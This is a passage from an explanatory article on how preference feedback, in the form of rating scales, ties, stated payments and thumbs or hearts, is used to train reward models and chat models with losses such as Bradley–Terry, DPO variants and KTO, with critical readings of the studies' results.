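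The feedback format can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human judges compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's ordinary responses won 34% of these comparisons, the score-trained model's picks won 39% and the choice-trained model's picks won 45%. When people scored responses separately instead, the choice-trained model lost its advantage, and both models' picks improved on Alpaca's ordinary responses by about 4 or 5 percentage points. A company that trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

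### How many points can people use?

There is some evidence that how strongly people say they prefer a response carries information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people preferred the same response again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance, but Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. The scores of two responses differed by 1.58 points on average when the scores and the choice favored the same response, compared with 1.28 when they favored different ones.

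Adding more and more points to a scale doesn't seem to help. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of the group's average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, respectively. These figures are high because averaging twelve people's scores removes most of the noise, and the implied reliability of a single student is about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

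Chatbot answers to open-ended questions were harder to score. On 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of such questions, the group's reliability on the 0–5 scale was 0.899, which implies about 0.43 for one student. So more than half of the variation in individual scores came from something other than differences between the answers.

Li and colleagues found that a wider range of numbers didn't help, but they allowed fractions on every scale, so a student could give 3.5 out of 5, and they didn't test a binary scale. In the film ratings that Kluver and colleagues studied, going from two points to six roughly doubled the information in a rating, and going from six to ten added nothing. A scale of about five or six points probably captures most of what one person can consistently report.

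### A proof that binary can be better

Even a five-point scale may be too fine if a developer uses it badly. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that ignoring how strongly raters say they prefer one item over another can make it easier to find the better of two items or to rank many items correctly.

In their model, an answer has a direction (A or B) and a strength k from 1 to K, with no ties. The probability of an answer is proportional to

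e^(φ(±gap)) × e^(ψ(k))

The gap is how much better A actually is than B. The sign is positive for answers that favour A and negative for answers that favour B. The function φ increases with the gap, so people choose A more often when it is much better. The function ψ determines how common each strength of preference is. If we ignore strength, a suitable choice of φ gives the Bradley–Terry model.

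Xu and colleagues compare two simple ways of finding the winner. One adds up the stated strengths, counting those for B as negative. The other counts every answer as one vote. Both methods become almost certain to find the right winner as the number of answers grows, but the risk of error falls faster with votes and eventually becomes negligible compared with the risk from adding up strengths.

Strength in this model acts like a random weight on each vote. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B, but each person rolls a die to decide how many times their vote counts. A is still likely to win, but a few high rolls among B's supporters could change the result.

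The amount of harm depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of the strengths, S, which is their average squared divided by their variance. If p is the share of people who choose A, the formulas that Xu and colleagues derive imply that adding up strengths takes about

1 + 1/(4p(1 − p)S)

times as many answers as plain voting for the same accuracy. In one of their examples, with four strengths that are almost equally common, S is 4.55. If 60% of people choose A, adding up strengths takes 23% more answers. If 90% choose A, it takes 61% more, although such an easy pair needs few answers anyway. For close pairs, the worst pattern with four strengths is for 80% of answers to have a strength of 1 and the rest a strength of 4. This lowers S to 1.78 and adds about 56%.

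### The test on film ratings

Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. They kept films with at least 200 ratings and compared each user's ratings for every pair of films. A user who gave one film five stars and another two stars counted as preferring the first by three. They dropped ties and used 70% of the comparisons for each pair to pick a winner. Then they checked how often users in the other 30% preferred the same film. Over 100 random splits, plain votes predicted these preferences more accurately, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

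But this test favours plain votes because, like them, it counts how many users prefer each film and ignores by how much. If 60% of users prefer film A by one star and 40% prefer film B by three, adding up the differences picks B, which has the higher average rating. The test still counts that as a mistake because most users prefer A.

### What if larger gaps get stronger answers?

The proof assumes that the gap affects who wins but has no effect on the stated strength once we know the winner. This is hard to believe. Xu and colleagues suggest using the model for badminton, with the winning margin as the strength. A champion's average winning margin would then be no larger against a beginner than against an equal.

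The evidence offered for the model is that large differences are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. This justifies making high strengths uncommon, but it doesn't show that strength is unrelated to the gap, because large differences would also be rare if large gaps were rare.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models with an ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for graded answers. It assumes that a person senses the quality gap between two responses with some random error, then picks the grade whose range includes the gap they sensed. The reward model learns the boundaries between grades, called thresholds, from the data along with the rewards.

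Suppose people can rate either response "slightly better" or "much better", with the threshold between the two at a gap of 2. The table compares this setup with a version of the model from Xu and colleagues that matches it when the gap is zero.

| True gap in A's favour | Share choosing A | "Much better" among those choosing A, if strength is unrelated to the gap | "Much better" among those choosing A, in the ordered logit model |
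|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 24% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 24% | 77% |

Suppose a developer counts "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 2, and wants to find the winner when the gap is 1. If the strength people report is unrelated to the gap, adding up the grades takes about 15% more answers than counting plain votes. In the ordered logit model, it takes about 14% fewer. So grades help only a little with finding the winner, even if people report larger gaps more strongly.

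Finer scales help much more with measuring the gap. When 99% of people choose A, about 60 graded answers are as informative as 400 plain choices under the ordered logit model, if the developer knows the thresholds. Only 1% choose B, but about 6% choose A and call it only slightly better, and their answers provide most of the extra information.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their reward models predicted stated strength to within one level about 85% of the time on new data. A model that always guessed a middling strength might also come within one level quite often, so this isn't strong evidence that strength follows the gap. But the repeat judgements and the score differences in the previous studies also suggest that it does. Stated strength is probably partly informative and partly noise, so neither column of the table is quite right.

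Even in the model from Xu and colleagues, a developer loses nothing by collecting grades, unless the finer question takes more effort or changes which response people prefer. The developer can still use only which response won and ignore the strength of the preference, which is the best method if strength really is random. The proof is therefore an argument against adding up raw grades, not against collecting them.

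The ordered logit model has a different weakness. It assumes that people who consistently prefer a response also call it much better. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a spelling correction and a medical correction each win 99% of choices, but most people might sensibly call the spelling correction slightly better and the medical correction much better. The model can't represent this, because it predicts the same grades for corrections that win equal shares of choices. The grades would show that the medical correction matters more, but the reward model couldn't fit both the grades and the shares exactly. One way to measure importance separately is to ask people what they would pay for each correction.

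### Ties and the meaning of "slightly better"

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, come down on the side of finer grades. They turn each grade into a number z between 0, for a clear preference for B, and 1, for a clear preference for A. A tie is 0.5 and "A is slightly better" might be 0.75. The training loss treats these numbers as partial wins:

loss = −z × log P(A over B) − (1 − z) × log P(B over A)

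The main condition is that the grades are unbiased, meaning the average grade for a pair must equal the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose that share is 80%. With binary answers, 80% of people answer 1 and 20% answer 0. With a tie option that counts as 0.5, 60% could answer 1 and 40% could call a tie. Both sets of answers average 0.8, so a reward model would learn the same thing from either one, given unlimited data.

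With limited data, the three-option scale works better because its answers vary less. Their variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for binary answers, so a developer could estimate the share equally well with fewer than half as many people. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that unbiased grades make a reward model no more prone to fitting random noise than binary answers do.

This doesn't contradict the proof in favour of plain votes, because the two conditions can't both be true when people use more of the scale than its extremes. If strength is unrelated to the gap, mild answers pull the average too close to 0.5. For example, if 80% of people choose A and half of each side give a mild answer (0.75 or 0.25), the average is 0.725 instead of 0.8. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove that bias.

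Liu and colleagues suggest making grades unbiased by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but annotators then have to guess what other people prefer rather than judge how much the difference matters. The spelling and medical corrections would both get a grade close to 1. Unbiased grades would help a developer that can collect only one judgement per pair, but they wouldn't show which improvement is more important.

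The researchers tested their method on two small language models. They used a larger reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer each response, then drew unbiased grades at random, rather than collecting grades from people. The table gives the accuracy of the trained reward models on RewardBench, a separate test.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
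| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The estimated share itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the training dataset, the choice of labels made a difference of less than one percentage point. Real annotators might not do as well, because the simulated ones met the condition perfectly.

Ties are also useful when they replace other data. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than two points in either direction, even when 75% of the pairs were ties. When all the pairs were ties, training failed because a reward model can fit every label by giving all responses the same score.

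Including ties most clearly improved the size of the reward gaps. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss on the estimated preference shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Reward models trained without ties were far too confident. Some developers nevertheless discard close calls. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the other two.

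Ordered logit training treats a tie as a reward difference that falls between the lowest thresholds on either side of zero. It doesn't need a fixed number for "slightly better", so it can adjust if annotators as a group avoid strong grades. But it assumes all annotators share the same thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that if the reward model can fit every grade in the training data, it can always fit them better by making all the rewards and thresholds larger. Developers therefore need to add a penalty to keep the numbers finite.

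### Learning how each person uses the scale

A developer can get more from a fine rating scale by studying the people who use it. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives during holidays. Every worker answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then grouped the answers into five-point and binary versions.

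The task was to predict 19 workers' answers to a question, given the answers of some of the other 20. One method counted the answers and pulled the result towards the average for all questions. The other used a neural network that had learned from other questions how each worker's answers related to everyone else's.

The network needed 44% fewer people to match the simple method on the five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. On the binary scale it gained almost nothing, needing about 17 people instead of 18. The simple method wastes information on a fine scale because it predicts how many people will answer above a certain point using only whether each answer is above that point. The network can learn that a particular person is a harsh judge, so a mildly negative answer from them suggests that most people will be positive.

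These savings are relative to simple averaging on the same scale, so they don't show that a developer needs 44% fewer people with five points than with two. They also apply to the whole distribution of answers, whereas reward models mostly need the share of people on each side. To estimate that share, the network needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the 11-point scale.

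The network also needs extra answers for training. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues with 10,000 questions, the simple method uses 20 answers per question, or 200,000 in total. The network needs 14 per question plus 20,000 for training, or 160,000 in total, which is only 20% fewer. The example assumes that the same people answer every question. A company could come close to this with paid annotators, but not with chatbot users who rate an answer once every few months. Opinions about family politics may also be easier to predict from a person's habits than opinions about chatbot answers.

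### When to ask for more than two options

If a company with a chat product only wants to know which of two responses people prefer, a plain choice is probably better. In the ordered logit example, grades reduced the number of answers needed by about 14%. If the longer question put off more than 14% of the people who would have replied, the company would lose more than it gained. Netflix's experience with stars suggests that the loss could be much larger. A tie option is the most promising addition, since it takes no more clicks and provided most of the benefit in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

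Paid annotators, by contrast, have already spent minutes reading the responses, so marking a grade adds little to the cost. About five levels should be enough. Simply adding up the grades works only if annotators give stronger grades to larger differences. An ordered logit model can estimate how a group uses the scale, and a network like the one in the Thai study can estimate how each person uses it if the same people judge many responses. Neither method helps with errors that the annotators can't spot.

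A developer can test whether grades reflect strength of preference by showing annotators some of the same pairs again a few days later. If annotators assign the grades at random, they should prefer the same response again as often where they first chose "slightly better" as where they chose "much better". About 150 pairs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

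## Do models improve when training uses preference strength?

Developers often collect information about how strongly annotators prefer a response, then discard it. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose between them on a scale that showed how strongly they preferred one over the other. The scale had eight points, four on each side, according to Lambert. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and trained on the remaining 160,000 or so as binary choices with equal weight.

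The repeat judgements in the last section suggest that stated preference strength is partly informative, so using it in training should help. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and most have produced small gains.

### Putting strength into the loss

The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison depends only on the gap, which is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin m from the gap, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

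loss = −log σ(gap − m)

Here σ is the logistic function. With a margin of 3, the reward model must score the winner 3 points higher to bring the loss down to what a tie would give without a margin.

In NVIDIA's version, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, call scaled Bradley–Terry, the strength multiplies the loss:

loss = −m × log σ(gap)

A pair with a strength of 3 then counts like three copies of a pair with a strength of 1.

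Developers can do the same in DPO, where β times the increase in the winner's log-odds over the loser's plays the part of the gap. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number they call an offset:

loss = −log σ(β × increase in log-odds − offset)

Whitfill and Slocum use regression instead. They ask labellers to state how much an improvement is worth, w, and minimise

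loss = (β × increase in log-odds − w)²

This loss replaces IPO's fixed target of ½ with the labeller's figure for preference strength. A reward model can use the same loss if the first term is replaced with the gap between its scores for the two responses.

Suppose a labeller rates the friendlier pasta recipe slightly better, with a strength of 1, and the correct painkiller dose much better, with a strength of 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart, first when they are equal and then when the preferred answer's reward is already 3 points higher.

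| Loss | Pasta, gap of 0 | Painkiller, gap of 0 | Pasta, gap of 3 | Painkiller, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin or offset | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Regression | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the learning rate changes the size of every push. A margin makes little difference at the start, but it keeps widening the painkiller gap long after the ordinary loss has almost stopped doing so. Scaling gives the painkiller three times the push throughout. Only regression stops at a definite gap, and it pulls the pasta rewards back together once they are too far apart.

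If everyone who judges a pair states the same strength, scaling leads to the same best-fitting gap as plain votes. The strength then matters only when the model can't fit every pair.

### Reward models

Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. The company trained three reward models for helpfulness, one without a margin, one with small margins (0 to 1) and one with large margins (0 to 3). The table shows the percentage of new comparisons in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

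| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average rose by only half a point, but the gain was largest on clear preferences, which Meta considered the most important for the finished chat model. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, more so when it was large, which could distort the gaps it was meant to get right. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

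Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the dataset grew. That makes sense if a reward model with more data can infer more from how consistently annotators choose. Another possible reason is that the chat models had improved. During the Llama 2 project, which collected over 1.4 million comparisons, the share graded "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply, and comparisons with that grade have a margin of zero.

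*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that adding a margin for strong preferences helped only slightly, because the reward gaps for those pairs were already large. Adding margins across the whole dataset helped more.

NVIDIA had more success with scaling. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a six-grade scale, which ran from the first being much better to the second being much better and had no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw grades was only moderate, at 0.49 where 1 is perfect. So the researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs whose grades varied too much and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, meaning no clear preference. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.88.

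They trained reward models on these pairs from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on separate helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 |

The margin made no difference overall, and scaling added 1.2 points. Part of that gain could be chance, and the effect varied by subject. Scaling helped most with difficult chat comparisons, while the ordinary loss did best on mathematics and code. Even so, scaling also beat the other two losses when training started from the regression model. However, the data were unusually clean because disagreements had been filtered out, which a company that collects only one grade per pair couldn't do.

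The regression model in the table learned from ratings of 0 to 4 that annotators gave each response separately. One advantage, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), is that the predicted ratings share a scale across prompts, so a developer can use them to discard every response below, say, 3. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so a reward of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a reward of 2 on another.

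NVIDIA used the scaled loss again for the conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Most developers still train only on which response was preferred, not how strongly, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Chat models

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chat model. Wang and colleagues also trained chat models directly on their pairs with ordinary, margin and scaled DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the three scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points. All scored slightly below the model they started from, which got 55.7. Reinforcement learning with NVIDIA's best reward model raised the score to 85.0, but because the training method was different, this doesn't show how much preference strength contributed.

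Amini and colleagues report larger gains, particularly with little data. In one test, they trained a small model to continue internet text without toxic language. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while DPO with an offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer. But the preference strengths came from an automatic toxicity classifier, so they were far more consistent than a person's ratings would be.

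Their summarisation test took preference strengths from people's scores of each summary, on a scale from 1 to 7. The offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores. If one summary scored 5 and the other 4, the offset was zero and the pair counted as in ordinary DPO. If they scored 7 and 1, the offset was 1.8, and with β set to 0.5, the winner's odds had to rise 36-fold before the push fell to 0.5. GPT-4 then compared summaries from the two trained models for 100 posts, at five settings of how randomly the models wrote. The model trained with offsets won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 posts, chance can easily move a result by 5 points, so only the 62% stands out.

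*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) collects preference strength with a binary question. An annotator sees two comparisons and says which preference is stronger, for example whether they prefer a correct dose over a wrong one more strongly than a friendly recipe over a plain one. In training, the current reward gap between the two responses in the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger preference.

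Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger can separate correcting a spelling mistake from correcting dangerous medical advice, even if 99% of people agree about both. Measuring strength therefore doesn't always require a rating scale. However, each answer shows only which preference is stronger, not by how much. Such comparisons can show that the medical correction matters more than either of two spelling corrections, but not that it matters more than both together. They also take more work, since the annotator has to read up to four responses.

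Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. In the first experiment, they derived the answers to the new question from those scores. In the second, they trained on only 5,000 pairs and had GPT-4.1 answer the question. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, and the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred its answer to one from a model trained with ordinary DPO.

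| Method | Accuracy, full data | Win rate, full data | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2 | 54.9 | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Margin from scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Scaled by scores | 72.1 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Comparing preferences | 71.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

Giving every pair the same margin serves as a control, because it uses no information about preference strength. It still beat ordinary DPO, so part of any margin's benefit comes simply from requiring a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Margins based on scores did better again, which suggests that the strengths themselves helped. Accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality. On the small dataset, scaling was the most accurate method, but its answers were hardly better than ordinary DPO's, while score-based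 margins lowered accuracy and improved the answers.

The reward model that judged the answers was trained on UltraFeedback, but an independent reward model gave the same ordering. A bigger limitation is that none of the preference strengths came from people. GPT-4.1 agreed 75% of the time with the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores, and people might agree less often.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

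Grades are still ordinal, but Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires strengths that a developer can add up across prompts. The researchers chose to measure strength in money, which economists have long used to measure how much people value things without a market price.

The CardinalPrefs dataset has over 25,000 comparisons, with prompts and responses from Arena and from Anthropic's 2022 data. Labellers ranked two responses, then entered the most they would be happy to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In a variant, they stated the value of the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labellers said that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer, which is worthwhile if the amounts are informative.

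Only five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled the data, and each training comparison had a single labeller. On a small shared set, they agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation so that someone who habitually named large sums wouldn't dominate.

Two randomly chosen examples suggest that the amounts aren't arbitrary. A labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. A more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than an acceptable casual one. But the first pair is an easy case, since one response doesn't answer the question.

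A model trained on the amounts also predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained with DPO. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first model was trained to predict amounts, including their typical size, while the DPO model was trained without them.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they cluster more tightly around the middle than they would in a logistic distribution. But the model describes how choices vary when people judge the same pair, not how strengths vary across different pairs, which depends on the pairs a researcher collects. The spelling example is a better argument against inferring strength from choices.

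### Adding up payments on three prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment tests whether labellers' stated payments help to choose between whole models. To keep the problem small enough for labellers to judge, the researchers used two models that gave different answers on only three prompts. Labellers compared the answers to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted a single number, the mix between the two models. The researchers counted a method as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred.

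Cardinal DPO (CDPO), which is DPO with the regression loss, was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The labeller preferred CDPO's answer in 32 of these and DPO's in 4, and had no preference in the other 12, which counted as correct for both methods.

If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins at least two of the three prompts, while CDPO favours the model with the larger total of stated payments. So in the experiment, adding up payments predicted people's overall choices better than counting wins. This is direct evidence that the amounts mean something similar on different prompts, and the best evidence in favour of the dataset.

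The experiment has three weaknesses. The labellers who stated the payments also made the overall choices, and having just put prices on three improvements, they may have felt they should choose consistently with them. The researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, so the measured advantage is probably somewhat too large. Finally, the experiment tested only a choice between two models on three prompts, which is very different from training a chatbot.

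### Training with perfect strengths

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preferences simulated by a reward model, which scored both responses in each pair. CDPO used the exact difference between the scores, while DPO used only the winner. The same reward model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

With the starting model's reward set at zero, CDPO's mean reward was 50% higher than DPO's. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with small differences, and CDPO's advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences, as the theory predicts. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as much of it.

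That conclusion goes too far, because no labeller could supply such data. The simulated labels had no errors and gave CDPO the same quantity that the final test measured. Labels from five people who agree on 67% of comparisons would be much less informative. The simulation also put DPO at a disadvantage, because the simulated judge always picked the higher-scoring response, however small the difference, and DPO couldn't learn about strength from inconsistent choices. The experiment gives an idea of how much perfect knowledge of strength could help, but it provides little evidence about what a developer would gain by asking people how strong their preferences are.

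### Training on real payments

The third experiment repeated the training with the labellers' actual choices and payments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important the difference in each test pair was and classified it as mainly substantive or stylistic.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
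| Same, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern fits Whitfill and Slocum's interpretation that CDPO trades style for substance, which is what a developer would want. But both models favoured the preferred response only slightly more often than chance, and on differences of substance both did worse than chance. Neither model seems to have learned much about which answers people prefer, so it is hard to conclude that CDPO makes a model prioritise substance over style.

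The largest accuracy gain was on the payment-weighted measure, but CDPO was trained on payments, so that measure favors it. On Claude's ratings, a more independent check, the gain was 3 points. The style figures match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so that group may have been very small. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more contests than DPO, but its win rate was still only 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for DPO. Tests of knowledge and reasoning showed almost no difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, DPO scored 56.7% and CDPO 56.4%.

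The results also depended heavily on β, the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With β = 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time. In CDPO's favour, it did at least as well as DPO at every setting, and the main results don't use the setting where it looks best. But a gain of 2 or 3 points is hard to trust when the results vary this much with β and have no margins of error.

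Another difficulty is that CDPO not only uses payments but also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. The natural control is IPO, which has the same squared error but gives every pair the same target. Neither training experiment included it. In the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, a margin without any information about strength accounted for part of the gain, and the squared error could have done the same here.

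### Do stated payments measure importance?

Participants said what they would pay for a better answer, but no money changed hands. People often name larger sums when they don't have to pay, although Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of such studies that found no major difference. If everyone exaggerated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error. The error would remain if people exaggerated more for medicine than for spelling, perhaps because it feels wrong to put a low price on health.

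The labellers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, so someone with no interest in data structures had to imagine what a student would pay for an answer about them. Labellers received bonuses for agreeing with one another, which encourages careful work but also rewards guessing what the others would say.

Measuring preference strength in money has an advantage when people want different things. Regression fits the average amount, so it would favour a response that helps a minority a lot over one that helps the majority a little, provided people stated their gains accurately. But wealth limits what people can pay. A student who needs a Pell Grant might gain more from hearing about it than a rich classmate gains from a shorter answer, yet offer less. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation reduces the effect of wealth, but it also hides real differences in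 how much people care.

A payment also measures only what the labeller thinks an answer is worth to the person paying. Like any finer scale, it can't reflect errors the labeller doesn't notice, and a labeller who enjoys flattery may pay extra for it. It leaves out harm to others too, since someone who wants fake reviews for a restaurant would pay for convincing ones even though they harm competing restaurants.

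No independent replication of the CardinalPrefs experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026. A replication would need fairly few resources, because the dataset is public and each original training run took about five hours on a single graphics processor. A researcher could train CDPO on the real payments, then again after shuffling the payment sizes among the pairs while keeping every winner the same. If the two versions did equally well over several runs, the gain would have come from the loss function rather than from what the labellers said about importance.

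## What happens when users' thumbs and hearts are used as a reward?

In nearly all of those experiments, the preferences came from paid annotators or from language models used in their place. Users of a chat product usually mark a single response with a thumb or a heart instead. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models on this kind of feedback and published accounts of what went wrong.

### Predicting the mark

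The simplest method is to train a reward model to predict whether a user will leave a mark. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Their reward model reads the conversation and a response, gives the response a score, and turns the score into a probability p with the logistic function. For each response in the training data,

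loss = −log p, if the user left a heart

loss = −log(1 − p), if the user did not

The chat model's reward is the predicted chance of a heart, so the method doesn't need a losing response.

The second line counts a missing heart as a negative judgement. But about 999 in 1,000 responses on Meta AI get no heart, and most of those users presumably read the answer and moved on. The reward model can still learn from this data, because it only has to predict which responses get hearts more often.

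Han and colleagues also tested whether labels on single responses can replace paired choices. They took Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap shrank with more data.

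### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

A developer can also train the chat model directly on the marks, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed for responses marked only as good or bad (*KTO*, 2024). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

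As in DPO, let r be the log of a response's new probability divided by its starting probability. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the responses that the model now writes. The loss is

w₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))), if the user marked the response good

w₂ × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))), if the user marked it bad

where σ is the logistic function and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the developer chooses. Training makes good responses more likely relative to the model's typical response, and bad ones less likely.

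The two methods are closely related. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression when a developer uses it to train a small classifier. An important difference is how they treat surprising marks. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a response that a user marked good, depending on the model's current rating of that response.

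| β(r − z₀) | Push from the classifier's loss | Push from KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the model strongly disagrees with the mark) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 (the model strongly agrees) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

KTO largely ignores marks that are very hard for the model to fit. This is useful if someone pressed the wrong button, but KTO could also ignore the mark from the one user in a hundred who noticed a wrong dose. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce it.

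The weights correct for an imbalance between good and bad marks. The researchers recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the good marks is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If users leave nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down should weigh six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up.

In their main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with KTO. For KTO, they split each pair into one good and one bad response. In another KTO run, they used only one response from each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

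| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

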